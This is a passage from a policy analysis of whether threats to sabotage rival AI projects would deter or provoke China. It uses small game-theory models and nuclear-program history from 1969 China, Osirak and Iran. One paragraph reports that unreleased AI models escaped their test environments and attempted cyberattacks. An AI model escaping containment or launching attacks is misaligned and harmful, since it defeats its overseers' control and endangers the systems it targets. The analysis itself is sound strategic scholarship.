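If that objection is right, the chip controls could backfire. Beijing has less reason to fear an American lead as long as it is confident that it can follow, and the controls are meant to make following harder. If they work, they may create the fear that Mazarr says is missing. They could also fail because China builds its own chips, in which case they will have angered Beijing without keeping it behind.

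American commentators are often more certain about Chinese motives than this evidence allows. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assert that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Their claim about second place is plausible, but a state can refuse second place out of pride or commercial ambition as well as fear, and a threat would affect it differently in each case. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026) blame the danger on distrust itself, which is close to the spiral model.

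Beijing's view could change quickly. Goldstein and Salib write that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A Chinese leader might take the call as a sign that something dangerous was close, or suspect that the companies wanted China to slow down too.

Delaney observes that people who favour MAIM should want to make China *more* aware of the risks of a race to superintelligence, and more concerned about them. This follows from the theory, since a government that isn't worried about those risks won't threaten sabotage. China's concern matters just as much if the United States makes the threat, because a Chinese leadership that expected a slow contest over applications would have trouble believing that Washington was acting out of fear. It would already have another explanation,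 since it has described American technology policy as containment for years.

### Which model does each government hold about the other?

American officials mostly talk as if the deterrence model described China. Bessent treats Chinese AI models as a danger that American strength protects against, and he doesn't seem to consider that this strength might frighten Beijing. His remark about preventing misunderstanding fits the spiral model. That concern has led to a dialogue and a communication channel, while the deterrence view has led to restrictions on chips.

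But the chip controls lack the assurance that deterrence needs. The broad controls on advanced chips apply whatever China does with its AI, and American officials have not said what China could do to get them lifted. A Chinese official who judged a future American promise by this experience would think that *q*, the chance of being attacked even after stopping, was high.

Chinese officials describe the United States as a greedy state that wants hegemony and uses safety as an excuse, and they say China wants only to develop in peace. If they believe this, they too apply the deterrence model to their rival, and they should expect concessions to invite more pressure. China's conduct in the trade war is consistent with that view. It responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and a truce followed that both leaders have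 since extended. Many things contributed to the truce, but an official in Beijing could easily conclude that firmness had worked.

On this reading, each government thinks that it is the threatened party and that the other responds only to strength. Chinese officials would then interpret an American sabotage threat using what they already believe about why Washington makes threats and how to respond. The two governments' public statements may be harsher than their private views, and both leaders have at least been willing to talk. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance depends on both men staying in power, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a Chinese planner deciding where to build a datacenter has to consider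 who will succeed him.

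## When does a sabotage threat deter, and when does it provoke?

A sabotage threat deters if it makes continuing look worse to the target than stopping, and it provokes if it makes stopping look worse, most likely because the target no longer believes that the threatener will leave it alone. Both effects come from fear. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) notes that fear sometimes causes escalation and sometimes deterrence. A small model can illustrate what determines which effect occurs, though its numbers are invented rather than estimated for any real government.

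### Stop or continue?

Suppose the target can either stop its AI program or continue it openly. Its choice depends on its estimates of two probabilities.

- *p* is the chance that the threatener will leave the target alone if it stops. Stopping costs the target nothing if the threatener does so, and 10 if it doesn't.
- *d* is the chance that sabotage will disable the program if the target continues. Losing the program costs 4. A program that survives is worth 0 to a security-seeking state, which only wanted to stay as safe as it was, and 5 to a greedy one.

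(The earlier inequality used *p* for the chance of attack on a state that continued. Here *p* measures trust in the assurance, which is 1 − *q* in the earlier notation.)

On average, the choices are worth

- stopping: −10 × (1 − *p*)
- continuing, for a security-seeking state: −4 × *d*
- continuing, for a greedy state: 5 × (1 − *d*) − 4 × *d*

*d* depends on the threatener's willingness to attack as well as its skill. If the target doubted that the threatener would dare to attack, it would set *d* low even if the threatener had excellent cyberweapons.

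The most debatable assumption is that losing the program to sabotage is less bad than stopping and then being betrayed. A sabotaged state still has its researchers and perhaps a saved copy of its model, so it can rebuild. A state that stopped may have sent its researchers home and let inspectors in before its rival betrayed it. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad can use 10 for both, which changes the results considerably, for example in the case of a first strike, discussed below.

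| *d* | *p* | Stopping | Continuing, security-seeking | Continuing, greedy | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −0.4 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −2.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −4.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | Neither |

In the first row, a fairly trusted rival makes a moderate threat. The security-seeking state, which is the less dangerous of the two, narrowly prefers to stop, while the greedy state continues because it has something to win.

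The threatener then displays its force, perhaps by demonstrating a new cyberweapon, which raises *d* to 0.8. If the target still trusts the threatener's promise, the greedy state now stops too, as the deterrence model predicts. But the display might also convince the target that the threatener wants an excuse to attack. If *p* falls to 0.6, stopping becomes the worst choice for both kinds of state. The security-seeking state, which complied before the display, now refuses, as the spiral model predicts. The greedy state also refuses, because in this model it is afraid too, like the insecure greedy state that Glaser described.

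Rearranging the payoffs shows how much trust a threatener can afford to lose. A security-seeking state stops when

10*p* + 4*d* > 10,

and a greedy state stops when

10*p* + 9*d* > 15.

Raising *d* by 0.1 therefore offsets a fall in *p* of 0.04 if the target is security-seeking, and 0.09 if it is greedy. A display that raised *d* by 0.1 and lowered *p* by 0.06 would bring a greedy state closer to stopping but push a security-seeking one further from it.

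Neither kind of state stops if *p* is below 0.6, even if sabotage is certain to succeed. A greedy state also won't stop unless *d* is above about 0.56, however much it trusts the promise. So a threatener needs a minimum level of trust to stop either kind of state, and also a minimum level of force to stop a greedy one.

A threatener that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces is gambling. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy, so that without the display the rival has a 70 percent chance of stopping. With the display, the rival certainly stops if *p* stays at 0.8 and certainly continues if *p* falls to 0.6. The display therefore improves the threatener's chances only if trust is more than 70 percent likely to hold. If the threatener were 90 percent sure that its rival was greedy, the display would be worth making even if trust were only slightly more than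 10 percent likely to hold. A government that overestimates its rival's greed will therefore take too little care to keep its own assurance credible.

### When the target can hide

Governments can also continue in secret. Suppose that hiding reduces the target's payoff by 1, because secret work is slower and more expensive. Suppose it also lowers *d* to 0.4, as it would if, for instance, the threatener found only half of all hidden programs and could disable 80 percent of those it found.

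At *p* = 0.6, hiding gives the security-seeking state

−4 × 0.4 − 1 = −2.6,

which beats continuing openly (−3.2) and stopping (−4.0). The threat has neither stopped the program nor left it where the threatener can watch it.

Hiding also undoes the success of deterrence in the second row of the table. It gives the greedy state

5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.4,

which is better than stopping even if it trusts the threatener completely. The security-seeking state still stops if *p* is above 0.74. A threat that seemed to restrain both kinds of state therefore restrains only the one that wanted safety.

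Once hiding is possible, making visible programs easier to destroy soon stops helping. When *d* passes 0.65, the security-seeking state prefers hiding to continuing openly, so raising *d* further affects its choice only by damaging trust. To stop the greedy state at *p* = 0.8, the threatener would need a better than two-in-three chance of disabling a *hidden* program. If it found only half of the hidden programs, it would fall short even with weapons that disabled every program it found. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise holds that mutual sabotage threats are stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it.

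Hardening AI projects against sabotage causes a related problem. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which they welcome. But they warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. In the small model, a threatener could then restore *d* only by the method most likely to destroy *p*.

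The model has no option to speed up the program, although speeding up would work much like hiding if it shortened the time the program was exposed. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often real governments have hidden or accelerated threatened projects.

### When a first strike looks best

The target could also attack the forces and networks that its rival would use for sabotage. Suppose this is worth −6, counting the war that would probably follow. With the original numbers, a security-seeking state would never attack, because even certain sabotage would be less bad, at −4.

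That changes if losing the program counts as a loss of 10. A state might rate the loss that high if it believed that having no advanced AI would leave it at its rival's mercy. A security-seeking state should then strike first only if three conditions all hold.

- Continuing openly is worse than −6, so *d* must be above 0.6.
- Hiding is worse than −6, so it must fail to bring *d* down to 0.5 or below.
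- Stopping is worse than −6, so *p* must be under 0.4.

For example, let *d* be 0.8 for an open program and 0.6 for a hidden one, and let *p* be 0.3. Continuing openly is worth −8, while hiding and stopping are each worth −7, so the state strikes. If hiding lowered *d* to 0.4, hiding would be worth −5 and the state would hide. If *p* rose to 0.5 instead, stopping would be worth −5 and the state would stop.

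With the same figures that lead the security-seeking state to strike, the greedy state hides, because hiding is worth −5 to it, which is better than striking. It is more willing to take the risk because it gains if the program survives, while the security-seeking state loses in every outcome. This assumes that both states value a strike equally, but a greedy state that expected to profit from a war might value it more.

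Higher stakes can also make a threat work better. If losing the program costs 10, *p* is 0.6, and hiding brings *d* down to 0.4, the security-seeking state stops (−4). With the original cost of 4, it would have hidden. A threat is therefore more effective against a state that believes the loss would be ruinous if that state trusts the promise, but more dangerous if it does not.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, derive a similar threshold. In their game, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and the other must decide whether to start a preventive war. It holds back only if the chance that a seemingly restrained rival will later turn aggressive is no greater than

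(cost of war) / (cost of domination by the rival).

If the loss from war is 6 and the loss from domination is 10, the limit is 0.6, so *p* must be at least 0.4. If the loss from war were 9, as it might be between nuclear powers, *p* would have to fall below 0.1 before attacking looked best. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries, but the target of a sabotage threat has to make much the same calculation. Governments that struck first may not have reasoned this way.

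### What the published models assume

Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as choosing among policies that include sabotage. It begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. Root finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes each makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AGI or its spread to other actors.

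In Root's first game, a rival can't give the target a useful assurance, because sabotage is the rival's best policy even after the target has stopped. A target that thought it was in this game should set *p* near zero, and then no amount of force would make it stop. MAIM can work only if the rival prefers to leave a compliant state alone.

The model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, is about speed. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, gaining *A*, while the other gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country costs both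 of them *c*, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI. Both countries know all these values. A country gains by accelerating against a slower rival when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 0.3. The left side is then 16. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, they are in what economists call a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to, because the shared danger would then exist anyway and holding back would only reduce its chance of winning.

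Abraham and colleagues don't include sabotage, but their model could represent a sabotage threat as a lower chance that acceleration succeeds. If the threat raised *x* to 0.45, the left side would fall from 16 to 4, and even a *c* of 10 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The threat looks purely helpful here because the model assumes that each country knows what the other wants and that neither has to trust a promise, so a threat can't cause them to misread each other's aims or lose trust.

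Their repeated version lets the countries keep investing until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development yields a lot in the meantime. In the simplest case, where each country keeps to one pace throughout, suppose the temptation to accelerate is 16 − 10 = 6. With a 5 percent chance of AGI in each round, restraint holds if steady development yields about 0.32 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50 percent chance, it must yield 6 more. The two countries will therefore find it harder to hold back when AGI seems close, which is also when a rival is most tempted to threaten sabotage. Repetition can help in this model, whereas Root finds that it adds to the instability, so the payoffs seem to matter more than repetition itself.

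Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two assumptions made by people who favour a race to superintelligence imply that racing would be disastrous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. If so, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. AI powerful enough to defeat every army would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government.

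They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If *r* is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperating pays when

10*r* > 2*r* + (1 − *r*),

or when *r* is above one in nine. Such a low threshold supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. It depends on the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to think its rival at least 50 percent likely to cooperate.

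Katzke and Futerman assume that states chiefly want to survive, which leaves out greedy states that might value a monopoly more than mutual restraint. They are right that a security-seeking state would want a way out of the race. But in one of their examples, such a state builds superintelligence anyway, because it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. They think the fear of conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement that leaders understood, without the promise of military action that some treaty supporters want.

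Abraham and colleagues expect a greater shared danger to encourage restraint, as do Katzke and Futerman. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace if each side can retaliate, so a worse war makes attacking first less attractive. In the paper's AGI race, one player's decision to wait doesn't reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because no credible second strike holds the other back. The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint makes everyone safer. A sabotage threat might make restraint safer for everyone, since a state that waited could still stop its rival, but only if the sabotage could stop the AI in time.

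*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between a leading state and a trailing one. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. In a winner-takes-all contest between equally matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable if the catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if it expected the other to race. Between these limits, each would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

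The two states can have different preferences if one is well ahead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both move at the same pace, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, while the trailing state prefers to race. A threat aimed only at the leader would not deter the state with more reason to gamble. Making victory less valuable discourages racing more evenly. If the winner's gain over the loser were only 70 percent as large, the limit of 1.6 for equally matched states would fall to about 0.8. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could have this effect, so it might achieve some of what states expect from the threat.

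The economics paper *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's if conflict would do them little harm and striking first brings a large advantage, which resembles a spiral. Otherwise, aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to back down, which resembles deterrence. Covert sabotage is one of the milder steps on the MAIM ladder. But if this result carries over to AI, and whoever sabotages first gains a lot by it, covert cyberattacks that do little harm may be more likely to start a spiral than threats of open war between nuclear powers.

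### What one round between two players leaves out

A real target could pause for a few months, rather than stop permanently, to see whether the threatener keeps its promise. Suppose that betrayal during the pause would lower the target's payoff by 3 instead of 10, because the target could still restart. In the small model, at *p* = 0.6, pausing would then be worth −1.2, compared with −2.6 for hiding. A threatener might therefore win compliance with a series of smaller demands where a single large one would fail. But a pause is safe only if the target can catch up afterwards, and a few months might be too long if AI had begun to automate its own development.

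Repeated rounds can also weaken the threatener's position. A target that has given in once may expect further demands, which makes stopping less valuable to it even if the threatener has kept every promise so far. If the target hides and the threatener finds out, each will trust the other less in the next round. A one-round model treats *p* as a fixed opinion, but it depends partly on how each side has behaved.

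Each government may also be both threatener and target. In the small model, the threatener has a certain chance of keeping its promise. In practice, it would also be watching for sabotage of its own program and might break the promise out of fear. Each state's *p* then depends partly on how frightened it thinks the other is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover cases where states have private information or see the same risks differently. These omissions matter more than most here because the spiral model depends on states' mistaken beliefs about each other.

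A third state weakens the assurance and also makes blame uncertain. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models several possible attackers and a defender that sees only unreliable evidence of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, which encourages the others to become more aggressive too. A public sabotage threat might have the same effect. If the United States had announced that it was ready to disable Chinese datacenters, Russia could sabotage one and expect China to suspect the United States first. China might then conclude that the American promise was worthless, even though the United States had kept it.

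Governments are also made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also has to win elections, which can favour policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Similar pressures could change the small model's result in either direction. A leader who feared looking weak would be more reluctant to stop, while a finance ministry that had never wanted an expensive AI program might welcome an excuse to cut it.

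## What did states do when their nuclear programs were threatened or attacked?

The closest historical evidence on sabotage threats comes from nuclear programs, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's program. States that faced such threats have negotiated, gone on alert, stopped some of their work and hidden some of it. Most of this evidence concerns attacks, though, and a state whose reactor has been destroyed has different choices from one that has only been threatened.

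### Which programs states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. There are not many, and Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* puts the number since 1941 at more than a dozen. Well-known examples are the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s.

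Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Attackers' decisions depended on whether they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in some other way. A history of violent conflict between the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. The link is clear, but its strength is uncertain because there are so few cases. Fox and colleagues got the same figures when they reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code.

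The dataset explains why states attack nuclear programs, but not how their targets respond. It also shows that governments attack the programs of states they already consider dangerous, which makes the responses hard to interpret. If a bombed state is hostile ten years later, the bombing may have made it hostile, or the attacker may have been right that it was dangerous.

### China in 1969

The clearest case of a threat without an attack began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a river island that both countries claimed. According to The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War*, there is a consensus on both sides that China's leaders planned the clash. More fighting followed, including a serious incident in Xinjiang in August.

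Moscow then went further and hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. On 18 August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed them. In September, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections raised the possibility of an attack in a London newspaper. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials had wondered for months whether Moscow would attack the sites.

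Chinese leaders did not believe the Soviet nuclear threats until they learned that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would respond to an attack, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the same explanation. Unlike public warnings, these inquiries looked like preparation for an attack.

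China's response fit both models. Its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, met Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in September, and border talks opened in Beijing on 20 October. But Chinese leaders suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They believed the Soviet threat, but not the accompanying promise that Moscow would hold off if China negotiated. Most of them left the capital before the Soviet delegation arrived, and China put its small nuclear force on full alert, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as the only time it has done so. The alert could easily have looked to Moscow like preparation for a Chinese strike.

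The threat did not stop China's nuclear program. In late September, between the prime ministers' meeting and the talks, China carried out two nuclear tests, including one of a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union wanted quiet on the border and had not demanded that China end the program, so the case shows that a threat to destroy nuclear sites can win a concession on something else. The threat also did lasting harm to Moscow's position, because fear of the Soviet Union helped push China towards the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

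Historians still disagree about how likely a Soviet nuclear strike was. An article from the Hoover Institution holds that Moscow seriously considered one, while others think it was bluffing to force China to negotiate. The article also attributes the talks partly to the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, which gave the two prime ministers an occasion to meet. Farley's *1969 Sino-Soviet War* repeats a Chinese writer's unconfirmed claim that Washington warned Moscow it would answer a nuclear strike on China with one of its own. If the claim is true, the Soviet Union may have held back for reasons that had little to do with Chinese concessions.

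Even China may not have been an aggressive state. It fired first in 1969, but many historians think its leaders meant the ambush to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. If they are right, China was a frightened state when it gave way that year.

### Iran in 2003

Iran's halt is the best evidence that pressure can stop weapons work itself, although nobody had specifically threatened to bomb Iran's sites. President Bush had placed Iran in an "axis of evil" in January 2002. That August, an exile group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. In the spring of 2003, American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq in about three weeks. In October, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, which makes reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs.

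American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence in a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate that Iran had also halted a secret nuclear weapons program in autumn 2003. They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared work was exposed. They inferred that Iran's leaders were weighing advantages and disadvantages rather than rushing to a bomb regardless of the consequences. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007, and the Energy Department had only moderate confidence that the halt had covered the whole program.

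At least four explanations fit the timing:

- Iran's leaders feared that the United States would invade them next, which would be a success for deterrence.
- The fall of Saddam removed the enemy that had given Iran its main reason to want a bomb. The program would then have stopped because fear fell, as the spiral model would predict.
- Secret work had become much riskier once inspectors knew where to look, and the Europeans offered a way to avoid United Nations sanctions.
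- Iran reorganised the work more than it ended it. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest that officials planned to keep some of it going under civilian cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had already concluded in 2015 that some weapons-related activities continued after 2003, though not as a coordinated effort.

The events came too close together to separate these causes, but later events are some evidence that fear of invasion was not the only one. By 2006, the United States was bogged down in Iraq and Iran was enriching uranium again, yet in 2007 the intelligence agencies saw no sign that Iran had gone back to designing weapons. But Israel and the United States were still discussing air strikes, so Iran had reason to fear an attack.

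### Osirak

Before bombing Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor, Israel tried to stop its construction in other ways. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis, describes attempts at diplomatic coercion, and according to a Huffington Post article, Israel also used sabotage and assassination. These efforts didn't stop construction, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to trace what followed the attack on the Osirak reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the attack, and the attack triggered a secret one. Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder and slower, and the program wasted much effort. But ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors discovered how far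 it had got only after it lost the Gulf War of 1991.

*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues instead that the strike on Iraq and a similar one on a Syrian reactor in 2007 set both programs back by much longer than it would have taken to rebuild. Syria is the stronger example because, as far as anyone knows, it never built another reactor, though civil war broke out there four years later. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, which may have made it easier for Syria's leaders not to respond.

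Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the Osiraq reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, so destroying it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. Even if it did, Braut-Hegghammer asks how the extra time was used. In Iraq's case, it was used for air strikes that achieved little, a containment policy that broke down, and finally an invasion.

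The two sides disagree mainly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor. He had already invaded Iran in 1980, and he invaded Kuwait in 1990. He might well have started a weapons program anyway, so Iraq fits Glaser's insecure greedy state better than the frightened but peaceful state of the spiral model. Still, the attack seems to have made Iraq's effort more determined and better hidden. INSS concedes that Israel's enemies have since built facilities that are harder to attack, and the International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can push a program underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

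### Iran since June 2025

In the spring of 2025, Donald Trump gave Iran about two months to agree to a nuclear deal and threatened to bomb it otherwise. Iran negotiated but refused to give up enrichment. It was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for weapons. It had first enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. On 12 June 2025, after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, two days before another round of American-Iranian talks, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

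| | Just before the strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known enrichment plants | Three in operation and one newly declared | Three in ruins or badly damaged, one whose location inspectors do not know |
| Uranium at 60 percent | About 440 kg | No inspector has verified it since the strikes |
| Inspections | Regular visits to declared sites | In the latest quarter, only the Bushehr power plant |
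| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A member | A member, though lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave |
| Stated policy on the bomb | Does not want one | Does not want one, but an influential clerical body wants a review |

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to have been running, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). But the IAEA lost track of the uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

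Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors in July 2025. In September it agreed to a plan for their return, but it cancelled the plan in November, after the United Nations had restored sanctions and the IAEA's board had criticised Iran again. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran a second time on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum ended that war in June, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) notes that the nuclear program had survived and that talks on it were stalled.

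Much of what remains of Iran's nuclear program is hard to observe. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reports that summer satellite images showed work continuing at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site that inspectors have never visited, while the bombed sites were mostly still. Iran had started digging there after earlier sabotage at Natanz. In September, Grossi reported movement around the complex but did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The IAEA has also seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps highly enriched uranium. Iran's fourth enrichment plant may be in the same tunnels. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant for the first time on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about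 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it doesn't know the plant's exact location.

Iran's public position on nuclear weapons has hardened but not formally changed. Lawmakers submitted a bill in September to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, said repeated threats had made a review of treaty membership and military doctrine an "unavoidable necessity". Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) adds that Rezaei, the security chief, had said the week before that Iran had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine. Khamenei, the supreme leader who had declared nuclear weapons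 forbidden under Islam, was killed in the war.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran for the missing inspections, accusing it of "stonewalling" and pointing out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran told the agency that it couldn't discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its program, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn.

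This closely resembles the invented example in which a sabotage threat made a refusal less informative. A government might keep inspectors out because it was moving uranium to a secret plant, or because it expected the next bombs to land wherever inspectors had been. The IAEA seems to recognise both possibilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has diverted none of its material, but also that it called the situation after the attacks "unprecedented" and proposed a gradual return to inspections.

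Iran has little reason to think that compliance would protect it. On 31 October, Trump said that the United States still had to "deal with" one or two targets, including Pickaxe Mountain, according to Xinhua. Four days later he said that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association. He has also hinted at winding the conflict down, according to Reuters' *Trump says US will 'see what happens' in conflict with Iran* (2026), but his position changes from week to week, so Iran can put little trust in such hints.

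Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that, as far as anyone knows, Iran has not resumed enrichment, tested a bomb or left the treaty. But the damage alone could explain the lack of enrichment and testing, and without inspections nobody can be sure that enrichment has not resumed.

### Threats without attacks

The cases of Osirak and Iran make threats look less effective than they may be, because states usually attack only after threats and pressure have failed. When a threat works, no attack follows, and the target has every reason to deny that it gave in. A study of only bombed programs would therefore miss the successful threats.

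An attack also has effects that a threat does not. It destroys equipment and kills people, which can slow a program however determined the government is. It shows that the attacker will use force, and it gives the target a humiliation to avenge. Iran was responding to new threats when it refused in 2026, but two countries had already bombed it twice in nine months, so its refusals are poor evidence of how a state would respond to a first warning.

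That leaves 1969 and 2003 as the better evidence on threats, though neither case includes a clear demand to stop a program or lose it. In both, the threatened state made a concession but kept the ability to continue its program. China held talks about the border and went on testing bombs, and Iran kept its enrichment technology. If the target of a threat against an AI project responded the same way, it might accept talks or pause its most provocative research, but keep the computers and researchers it would need to resume.

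### How far the record carries over to AI

Osirak was a single reactor, and Iran had three working enrichment plants. A country with a large AI industry has many more datacenters than that. The biggest training runs need enormous sites that are easy to find, so a first attack might do a lot of damage, but a trained model is easier to save than the datacenter that produced it. Inspectors lost track of a few hundred kilograms of Iran's uranium, which a government could move by truck. A trained model is far easier to move and, unlike uranium, it can be copied to another building before an attack.

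Limits on nuclear programs are also clearer than limits on AI projects. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, and inspectors could measure whether Iran stayed within the limit. A government that wants to comply with a threat against an intelligence recursion has no comparable number to follow.

*Commercial use* means a state would lose more by complying. Iraq and Iran both described their nuclear programs as civilian, but neither economy depended on them. AI datacenters serve banks, hospitals and ordinary companies, some of them foreign, so shutting them down would do the target more economic harm, and attacking them would hurt more bystanders, possibly including the attacker's own firms. This probably makes a threat against a whole AI industry less believable than one against a reactor. A threat against a single research project would be easier to believe,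 if the attacker could tell which building it was in.

Iraq's secret program took most of a decade to approach a bomb, and its enemies didn't discover their mistake in that time. If AI research became as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a six-month delay could decide who reached superintelligence first, so a strike that only delayed a rival would be more useful than it was in 1981. Neither government would have years to learn whether the other had acted out of greed or fear.

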